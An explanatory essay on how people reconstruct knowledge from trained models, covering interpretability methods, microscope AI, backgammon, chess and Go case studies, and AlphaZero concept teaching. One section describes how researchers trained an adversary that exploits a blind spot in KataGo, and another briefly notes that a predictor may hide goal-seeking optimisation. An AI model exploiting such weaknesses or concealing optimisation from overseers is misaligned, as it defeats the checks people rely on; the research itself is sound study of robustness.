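# Can people cheaply reconstruct what trained AI models discover?

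## What it means to reconstruct a model's knowledge, and what has to be paid for

Machine learning models now play chess and Go better than any person, predict the shapes of proteins and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Their developers can rarely say in full what a model has learned, because the knowledge is stored in millions or billions of numbers rather than in a document. Reconstructing a finding means putting it in a form that a person can state, justify and use without the model. This takes work, sometimes a great deal, and it is an open question whether the work grows as models improve.

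### How a network comes to hold knowledge nobody wrote down

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and a measure of error. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to enter rules about proteins or grammar. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

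Some models learn through self-play, improving by playing against themselves instead of starting from human examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess this way without studying human games, so some of its knowledge may be new to people. Its strength alone does not prove that its knowledge is new. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, point out that a machine can also win through raw computation, as early chess engines did by combining human chess knowledge with a search through vastly more variations than a player could consider. People can learn something new from a machine only if it reasons in a new way over familiar knowledge or has knowledge that they lack. Schut and colleagues call the machine's knowledge M and human knowledge H, and they search M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has.

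Looking inside a network means reading its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with each input, such as a sentence or a chess position. A reader can't make sense of the raw numbers, so researchers have built several tools to interpret them.

A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a known concept, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. A concept vector is a direction in the activations that stands for one idea. If h is the list of activations and φ is the direction, the product φ·h roughly measures how strongly the idea is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the network's behaviour towards that idea. Barez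 and colleagues consider treating ideas as directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need a person who already has the concept in mind. It rewrites h as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and its training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|. The first term measures the gap between the activations and their rebuilt copy ĥ. The second penalises the total strength of the features, Σ|zᵢ|, which keeps most of them at or near zero. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and tries to name it. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the network does.

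Two other tools work on a model's outputs. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces data or a network's answers. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and Mathlib is its main shared library of mathematics.

### Using an answer, trusting it, understanding it, doing without it

People who ask whether humans can learn from a model often confuse four different things. Suppose a model forecasts the positions of planets. An astronomer uses its answers by pointing a telescope where it predicts a planet will be. By comparing hundreds of forecasts with the sky, the astronomer also learns how often they are right. Understanding why they are right takes a theory of gravity. Doing the task unaided means working out next month's positions without the model.

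Having one of these does not guarantee the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted the movements of the planets fairly well using only arithmetic, with no theory of what moved them. A mathematician who has used Lean to check a proof can be sure that the formal statement is true without understanding why. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) retells a standard example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Both deductions are valid, but only the first explains why its result is true.

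The model may also contain no explanation to recover. Posner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits and then probed what they had learned. The models predicted the trajectories accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. An astronomer could use and verify those forecasts but would not find the law of gravity in the network.

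Reconstructing a model's knowledge requires more than a reliable answer but somewhat less than a complete theory. A chess player who can state a new principle, support it with results and apply it in play has reconstructed it, even if the deeper reason it works remains unclear. In mathematics, however, that reason is often what people most want to know.

### The four costs

Finding something that a model knows and people do not takes effort. Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from single language models, and someone looking for a discovery has to sift out everything that people already knew. Testing a model from outside is quicker, since it requires only running the model and comparing its output with reference answers. According to Barez and colleagues, studying the internals takes computing and researcher time, complicates experiments and slows progress. *Open Problems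 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the work requires expertise in machine learning and interpretability, as well as enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a significant new pattern, and that this mix of skills is rare in many fields.

Once somebody has located the knowledge, they have to state it in a form people can understand, such as words, a formula, a picture or a set of examples. This can take a lot of work because a network may rely on concepts that people have no words for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, automated this step for language models, so people don't have to write the first draft of a description. One copy of the model turns activations into a text description, another copy turns the description back into activations,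 and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team used independent methods to validate its case studies.

Checking a description of a network involves two separate questions. The first is whether the network works as described, which researchers test by strengthening or suppressing a feature and watching whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The second is whether the claim is true of the world, which examining the network cannot settle. Posner and colleagues cite a study of models trained on single-cell data, in which the models' internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. The work needed to check a claim depends heavily on the subject. Checking a proof written in Lean takes computing, while checking a claim about a protein takes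 laboratory experiments. A claim about patients may take years to check, however many people work on it. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontier of science or medicine.

The last requirement is the effort a person spends learning a finding before they can use or explain it. Every new learner has to repeat this effort. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) describes it with a simple model. Suppose N researchers each explain their own work once, at effort a, and each study everyone else's, at effort b apiece. Each of them then spends roughly a + bN. Better explanations raise a and lower b, and in a large field b matters far more because it is multiplied by N.

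Suppose a team spends 200 hours writing up a finding and each reader needs 20 hours to master it. With 10 readers the total is 400 hours, and with 1,000 readers it is 20,200. Another 300 hours of writing that halved each reader's time would save more time than it took once more than 30 people had learned the finding. That extra writing takes skill because, as Olah and Carter observe, refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. For proofs, this refinement is called digestion, which means reworking a correct proof until people see why it works and can build on it.

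Saving work at one step can add work at another. Schut and colleagues showed grandmasters example positions instead of putting AlphaZero's concepts into words. This left less work for the researchers but more for the players, who had to generalise from the patterns. Four of the strongest players in the world could do that, but a club player might get much less from the same positions.

All four requirements can be measured in expert hours, computing, experiments or elapsed time, but these units are hard to convert into one another. Money can buy more computing, but it mostly can't buy a world champion's time, and it can't make a five-year trial finish in one year. A figure in expert hours also means little unless the reader knows who the experts were.

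### Cheap compared with what?

A reconstruction that takes 500 expert hours can be a bargain or a waste, depending on what one sets it against.

The natural comparison is between the cost of reconstructing a discovery and the cost of originally making it. This tends to make reconstruction look cheap, because training a large model is expensive. But one training run can yield many findings, and there is no agreed way to divide the training cost among them.

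A scientist may care more about how much effort people would have needed to find the same thing without the model. Any estimate of this is nearly always a guess, since nobody can rerun history without the model. The best proxy is how long people had already tried and failed, which works better for a famous open problem than for a question nobody had thought to ask.

The strongest alternative to reconstructing a model's knowledge is simply using the model. A trained model may answer in seconds, and someone who needs only that answer has no reason to spend months understanding it. Reconstruction is worth the effort when the model is unavailable, when the stakes are too high to take its output on trust, or when the understanding also helps with questions nobody has asked the model. Posner and colleagues give a reason to expect this last benefit. They describe a good explanation as a small set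 of reusable mechanisms that covers many observations, so each new phenomenon takes less extra information to explain than the one before. The benefit is easy to undervalue because it comes late and is spread over cases that nobody counted at the start.

### Microscope AI

Microscope AI, a proposal for using advanced AI safely, can work only if reconstructing a model's knowledge doesn't take too many resources. Evan Hubinger (2019) presented the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* as his own reading of Olah's thinking. In a comment under the post, Olah called the account pretty accurate and credited the name to Nick Cammarata, a fellow interpretability researcher.

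People who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI) have mostly assumed that developers will build agents, systems that take actions in the world. Under Olah's alternative, developers train a model to predict a body of data, and the model never acts. People inspect its internals to learn what it has picked up, then decide what to do. Hubinger illustrates the idea with Google Translate, which is valuable today for the translations it produces. The microscope version would be an interface that gave people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system.

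Hubinger returned to the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) and added that developers should verify during training that the model only predicts and does not search for actions that serve some goal. He doubted that the two can be sharply separated, since a model that can work out the best move for somebody else is probably already running some kind of optimisation. A model is therefore not harmless by definition just because it cannot act directly.

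The other difficulty is cost. A company that deploys an agent avoids all four costs, while a company using a microscope incurs them for every piece of knowledge it wants to use. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and had more hope for other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. Hubinger thought microscopes could be practical where the leading developers were far enough ahead to accept the delay, or where the work consisted of a few important decisions, so that human time was a small part of the expense. He ruled them out for fine motor control and for large numbers of small decisions. He left open at what cost people could extract what a predictor had learned, since that depended on tools that did not yet exist. Olah predicted that models would become easier to read up to about human level and harder beyond it.

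Modest versions of this now exist. Besides the chess work, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, which researchers used to study how facial features sway judgments. It also lists a network that revealed previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells. Each of these projects extracted one kind of finding from one specialised network, which is far less than reading out everything a general model knows.

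Two of the best-equipped teams no longer treat that larger goal as their main one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later, which Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributed largely to the pressing need to monitor and investigate misbehaving models. These choices reflect urgency as well as difficulty. A person can also recover a single finding without explaining the whole network that holds it.

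Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has become more optimistic. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The essay's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. If it holds, finding what a model has learned would take less work, because researchers would not first have to train a sparse autoencoder to untangle the network. They would still have to pick out the neurons that stand for something people did not already know.

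## Learning by studying a model's play in backgammon, Go and chess

Studying a game-playing program's moves without examining its network is the way of learning from it that takes the fewest resources. A player goes through a finished game, compares each move with the program's choice, and uses the program to see what would have followed a different move. When the program repeatedly chooses the same kind of move, the player guesses a rule that would explain the choices and tests it in the next game. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, searched AlphaZero's activations for the concepts they taught to grandmasters. Backgammon and Go players have mostly needed only a program, a computer and time to study.

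### How backgammon players changed their openings

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an early case, a neural network called TD-Gammon that learned backgammon by playing against itself. In backgammon, two players roll dice to move their checkers around a track, and landing on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start. On each turn, TD-Gammon scored every position it could reach and chose the one with the best expected result.

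TD-Gammon's clearest lesson concerned three opening rolls, 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For about 30 years nearly all experts had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called slotting. The checker is exposed there, but if the opponent misses it, the player can quickly build a strong position. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an analysis in which TD-Gammon got better results by splitting the two checkers at the back, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few top players did well with the split in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

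Robertie's evidence was a rollout, in which the program plays each of the two positions to the end several thousand times with different dice and compares the average results. This usually took several hours of processor time for a single decision. Once someone had run it, the result could be stated in one sentence and any player could use it immediately. Tesauro doesn't say how many hours experts spent studying, but the finding went from a magazine article to near-universal practice in about three years.

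The program plays both sides in a rollout, so a flaw in its play can affect the result. Tesauro replies that even programs of middling strength had given reliable rollouts in most normal positions. Tournament results provided a noisier check that did not depend on the program.

Players also had to know that TD-Gammon's ranking of two moves was far more reliable than its score for either. Its estimate of a position was often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, yet it chose between moves at master level. The positions that follow from two candidate moves are similar, so its estimates for both are off by about the same amount, and the errors cancel when the moves are compared.

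Another lesson went against stronger intuitions. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose instead to use half the roll to move two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would have rejected this because they thought the 21 point was the better anchor (a secure foothold on the opponent's side of the board). A rollout estimated that TD-Gammon's play was better by nearly a tenth of a point. From results like this, experts concluded that the 17 point is a much better anchor than most of them had realised. They can state and follow that rule, but it doesn't explain why the point is so good.

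Players could learn all this from TD-Gammon even though it was not stronger than they were overall. Version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its judgement in complex positions was far better than his own, but found its technique weaker in simpler positions where a person can calculate the best play. Anyone who copied all of the program's play would have copied its mistakes too.

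### Perfect answers without principles

Chess endgame databases make a useful comparison because their answers are exact and no program had to learn them. To build one, a computer lists every position with a given set of pieces, then works backwards from the checkmates to find the result of each position and the length of any win. A player can look up the best move in any of these positions, but the database contains no general principles for playing the ending.

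Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built an endgame database for king and queen against king and rook. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players called this ending easy to win, but repeatedly failed to win it against the computer's defence.

In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win the endgame against Belle, Thompson's chess program. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne conceded the draw after 45. Rubery recounts in *MARK RUBERY CHESS* that Browne came better prepared to a rematch and won the rook on move 50, just within the limit. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, attributes the last 16 moves of that game to a repeating zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be safe if they did not have to move. Browne had learned to win the endgame unaided, but nobody seems to have recorded how many hours that took him.

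An ending with one more piece was considerably harder to learn. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) covers two bishops against a knight, for which Thompson had also supplied a database. John Roycroft, whom the paper describes as the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending and then took a test, which showed that he had mastered only part of it.

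The researchers next studied two bishops against a queen, an ending with about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had overawed the grandmasters, though some may have been busy. The database was also hard to validate. The only known way was to build another from scratch, and the team spent five months resolving discrepancies that appeared when it moved its systems to a new computer.

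People eventually extracted principles from such databases. The grandmaster John Nunn analysed more than twenty types of ending from Thompson's data in three books published between 1992 and 1995. But a source's accuracy does little to make it easier to learn from. Backgammon players switched from slotting to splitting so quickly because one short rule covers a decision that comes up at the start of many games. When no short rule describes the best play, even a perfect database gives the player only a hundred million separate facts.

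### What changed in professional Go after 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Strong programs that anyone could run followed in late 2017. Researchers have decades of professional game records, so they can compare how professionals played before and after these programs appeared.

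*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality of professional Go players' moves by comparing each one with the move the program KataGo chose in the same position. Winning percentages cannot show whether professionals improved, because they mostly play one another and one player's win is another's loss. The study covered 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. A move's score is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it lowers the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo estimates a 55 per cent chance of winning after its own move and 52 per cent after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

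To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the records, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50, and one where it comes at move 20 scores 40.

The quality of moves changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. After allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game, Shin and colleagues found that ordinary moves improved by 0.60 percentage points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this adds up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chances that the player no longer gives away. Novelty also rose. The moves that first took a game into new territory improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as the others. Before the programs arrived, such a move was on average 0.61 points worse than an ordinary one,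 and afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. This smaller gap does not show that novelty made people play better.

With KataGo as the judge, professionals who study programs may score higher simply because they have come to agree with programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) provides some evidence that the score measures real strength. It used a similar measure with another program, Leela Zero, as the judge. In games between professionals, the winners' moves gave up 3.43 percentage points on average and the losers' 3.88.

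Professionals might also have memorised the programs' openings without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 per cent of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21. So did the quality of replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. Novelty still increased when they counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's. Novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated as if people could already have seen them.

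These results are strong evidence against the idea that players memorised whole sequences, but weaker evidence against the idea that they memorised fragments. A position can be new as a whole even if both players have memorised the pattern in each corner of the board. Professionals could also have used a program to study the most likely deviations in advance. Some of the gain may therefore come from memorising more patterns and judging better when to use them.

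### Watching AlphaGo and questioning Leela Zero

For a year and a half, professionals could study AlphaGo's moves but could not use the program to analyze other positions. DeepMind released game records, including 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, but kept the program private. Players argued about the purpose of the moves. The open-source program Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, and tools built on such programs let people enter any position and see promising moves, the estimated winning chances after each and the expected continuation. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how much it lowered the estimated winning chances.

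Shin, Kim and Kim compared the two periods using 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. Over the first 50 moves of a game, the gap between human and program moves barely changed after AlphaGo's victory, but it fell markedly once players had programs of their own.

Other things also changed in those years, so the researchers compared players who had access to the programs with professionals doing South Korea's compulsory military service. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months while they are young, and those in the army had little time or computing power for study. After the open-source release, players with access gave up 0.28 percentage points less per move than those in the army, with a standard error of 0.09. Between AlphaGo's match and that release, the estimated advantage was only 0.08, with a standard error of 0.13, so it may have been zero. Using players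 who served in 2015, before either event, the researchers found that service alone made no significant difference.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning and gain little from its actions alone. They use "reasoning" loosely, since the tools show moves, numbers and continuations without explaining them in words. Players gained the ability to ask about any position they chose and get an answer at once. The evidence for the military comparison after 2017 is good, but the contrast between the two periods is less certain. Chance could explain the difference between the two estimates, and players may have needed more than a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

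Players also improved in only part of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim saw no clear improvement between moves 51 and 140, even after the programs became available. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2022), Choi, Kim and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and likewise found the largest gains early in the game. Younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled professionals more than the strongest. Opening positions resemble one another from game to game, so a lesson from one is likely to be useful again, but by the middle of a game the stones have interacted in ways that may never recur.

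Players may also be choosing harder middle games than they used to. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the parts of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo estimate who would own each point at the end of the game, added a stone at random, and recorded how the estimates shifted. They then treated groups of stones and disputed areas as a network, with stronger links between those that are close together and respond to the same added stones. Their measure of tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when a single move can affect many areas at once.

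Tension in professional games was higher after 2016 than before, and close to the level in Leela Zero's games. Human error rates rise through the middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. If professionals now choose positions that are harder to play, they could have improved somewhat even if their error rate has not changed.

AlphaGo probably doesn't account for the whole change in style, because tension began to rise in 2008, eight years before the match with Lee Sedol. It had been fairly stable until 2007, and it peaked between 2016 and 2019 before settling at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to the first programs that used random simulated games to choose moves, such as Crazy Stone, but the timing alone doesn't prove that professionals were learning from them. Higher tension also doesn't necessarily mean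 better play. Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners fight at close quarters and leave weak groups all over the board.

### When players copy the move and miss the reason

A player who memorises a program's sequence knows the right answer to each move in it. But the opponent may play a move that the program rejected because a precise reply refutes it. That reply isn't in the sequence, so the player doesn't know how to punish the mistake. To prepare for this, the player has to learn why the obvious alternatives fail at each step, which multiplies the number of positions to study.

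Professional Go players seem to have done much of that work, judging by their better replies to opponents who left the program's best line. This evidence doesn't show how often amateurs, who have less time and understand the position less well, don't know how to continue after an opponent's first unexpected move.

In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online tournament game, and she later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim found that over the first 50 moves she gave up 1.02 percentage points per move in that game, compared with 2.35 in the other 51 games of her career. The program improved her moves in that game, but a player who only relays a program's answers learns nothing she can use without it.

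Copying can also narrow play across a community. Cerioli and colleagues cite research that found board game players converged on fewer patterns after exposure to AI. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, since players can all abandon the old sequences and settle on the same new ones. Cerioli and colleagues warn that, without careful teaching, learners may passively copy a program's output instead of thinking critically.

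Copying a program is also risky because the program may be wrong. For several years, the strongest public Go programs shared a serious misjudgement that nobody noticed.

### How an amateur learned to beat KataGo

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the research organisation FAR AI and several universities found the misjudgement by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could see which moves KataGo would make in a position, but not its weights. It practised against KataGo instead of against itself, and each time it began winning consistently, the team switched to a stronger version of KataGo.

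The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. Learning this took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The team patched the flaw by hand and continued training.

The adversary then found a better plan. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and slowly surrounded it. KataGo treated such groups as almost impossible to capture and reacted too late. Training this adversary took 14 per cent of the computing used for KataGo. The adversary won 96 per cent of games against a superhuman version that simulated 4,096 moves before each of its own, and 72 per cent against one that simulated 10 million.

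Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's game records until he could carry out the plan himself, without computer help during play. *Human games*, the team's page of match results, lists his 14 wins in 15 games against the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

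The amount of computing needed to find this weakness is known fairly well, but the effort a person needs to learn it is not. Neither Gleave and colleagues nor *Human games* gives the hours Pelrine spent. Mezha.Media, relaying an interview in the Financial Times, quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult". It was easier for later learners because the team published a video lesson. Other Go enthusiasts have used the attack against further strong programs.

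Pelrine may have learned a more general version of the idea than the adversary did. Without further training, the adversary won only 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won six out of nine. Nine games is a small sample, and the settings in the two tests may have differed, but a person who knows that the opponent overrates rings can adapt the plan when the opponent replies differently.

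Several things made this lesson easy to learn. The adversary was a poor Go player in every other respect, and Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Its games therefore repeated one plan, whereas a strong program's games mix hundreds of ideas that a student has to separate. The plan could be stated in one sentence and tested within an hour in any game against a bot. But it exploited a blind spot in KataGo, so it is of little use against a person who can see that the ring is in danger.

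Pelrine could state the weakness, demonstrate it and use it without a computer, which is enough to count as reconstructing it, even though the game records do not show why the network misjudges rings. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

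## Extracting a concept from AlphaZero and teaching it to grandmasters

People who study a program's games have to guess the idea behind each move, and they mostly guess ideas they already have. For example, chess players who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often pushed the pawns at the edges of the board, a pattern they could spot because they already had words for it. Schut and colleagues argue that this approach limits what people can discover, so they searched the network's activations instead.

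### Probing for concepts that already had names

Earlier work had shown that AlphaZero's activations contain recognisable chess ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) wrote each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for having both bishops returns 1 or 0, while the one for king safety returns a graded score. They took some functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more.

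For each concept, the team trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions, repeating this for every layer of the network and many stages of its training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million, then improved rapidly. Probes trained on only the raw board, or on the activations of a network with random weights, also did poorly, so the trained network must have been computing this information itself.

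Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion on the team, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He judged that the program had learned the value of the pieces first and king safety later. The team found the same order when it measured which concepts predicted the network's evaluations.

But a probe can find only a concept somebody has already defined. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing features outside their list. They also tried a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without labels, but most of the patterns it found in the later layers remained unexplained.

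### Collecting good and inferior continuations

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 preprint, describes a way to find concepts in those layers without naming them in advance. The method uses both parts of AlphaZero, the network and the search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search then explores sequences of moves, running the network on each new position and returning most often to the promising ones. This produces a tree of continuations, with an estimated value and a visit count for each.

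The team first chose positions where AlphaZero was likely to be using an advanced concept. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61 per cent of the points, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions chose different moves.

For each position, the team took the best continuation from AlphaZero's search tree and a worse one. If the two had similar values and visit counts, they discarded the pair, because AlphaZero's choice might have been arbitrary. They also collected worse continuations that branch off from the best one a move later, two moves later, and so on. Each extra comparison rules out some vectors that would have fitted by accident, and makes it less likely that one vector mixes several ideas. Because they compared whole continuations instead of single positions, the team could look for ideas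 that guide a plan.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions in layer 19 and 6,771 in layer 23, compared with 7,857 and 6,544 for the human games. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so the difference arose inside the network. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but it doesn't show that the extra directions are worth learning.

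### Solving for a concept vector

Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after t moves of the good continuation and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of the inferior one. The team looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

T is the length of the continuation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the good continuation as in the inferior one. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most entries to zero, which leaves out information irrelevant to the concept. When a good plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally optimal.

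Suppose a layer had three numbers instead of 16,384. After one move, the good continuation gives (5, 2, 1) and the inferior one gives (1, 1, 4), a difference of (4, 1, −3). After two moves, they give (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1), a difference of (2, −1, 1). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a usable version must require a minimum gap, say 1.

The vector (1, 1, 0) meets that requirement, with gaps of 5 and 1, and its entries sum to 2. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also meets it, with gaps of 2 and 1, and its entries sum to only 0.5. No smaller vector meets it, because no entry in the second difference is larger than 2. The solver would therefore return (0.5, 0, 0), which means the first number alone is enough to tell the two continuations apart.

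After finding a vector, the team searched for other positions in which the vector separates the good continuation from an inferior one in the same way. They called these positions prototypes and used them to teach networks and then people.

### Discarding concepts that are useless or familiar

Many of the vectors represent ideas that people already know, or fit only a single position. The team used two automatic filters to remove these vectors before involving any grandmasters.

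The teachability filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept. For the student, the team used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts that the team plotted, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student as much about those positions as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

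This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues report that figure when describing the rule for choosing a student, so some concepts may have been removed because every available version of AlphaZero already played the positions too well to serve as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

The novelty filter tests whether a concept's vector, v, can be reproduced more closely from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The team extracted a set of basic directions from the activations for each group of games, then measured how closely a combination of each set could match v. For example, if v = (3, 4) and the human games supply the single direction (1, 0), the closest match is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's games supply (0, 1), the closest match is (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. The error is 7 lower for AlphaZero's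 games, so the concept passes. The team repeated the test with different numbers of directions, and a concept had to pass every time.

The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. But the novelty filter compares games, so it can count an idea as new even if grandmasters fully understand it, because the idea seldom comes up against human opponents. Asking top players to find the moves is a better test of novelty.

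### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The team recruited four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The players first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last round and never told the players which ones shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

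| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows why the players found the ideas strange. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. If Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn's advance has weakened the position around Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

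That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle, AlphaZero's plan includes advancing a pawn in front of White's king, which the player called useful but "not natural". Players also described the ideas as "clever" and "something new". After seeing one solution, a player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

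### How much the scores prove

With four players and about a hundred answers, chance could have had a large effect. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one, but they also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe it as statistically significant. That standard error is too small for their own counts of eight gains, three ties and two losses, which give a net gain of 11 puzzles and imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice 0.32, so there was probably some real improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

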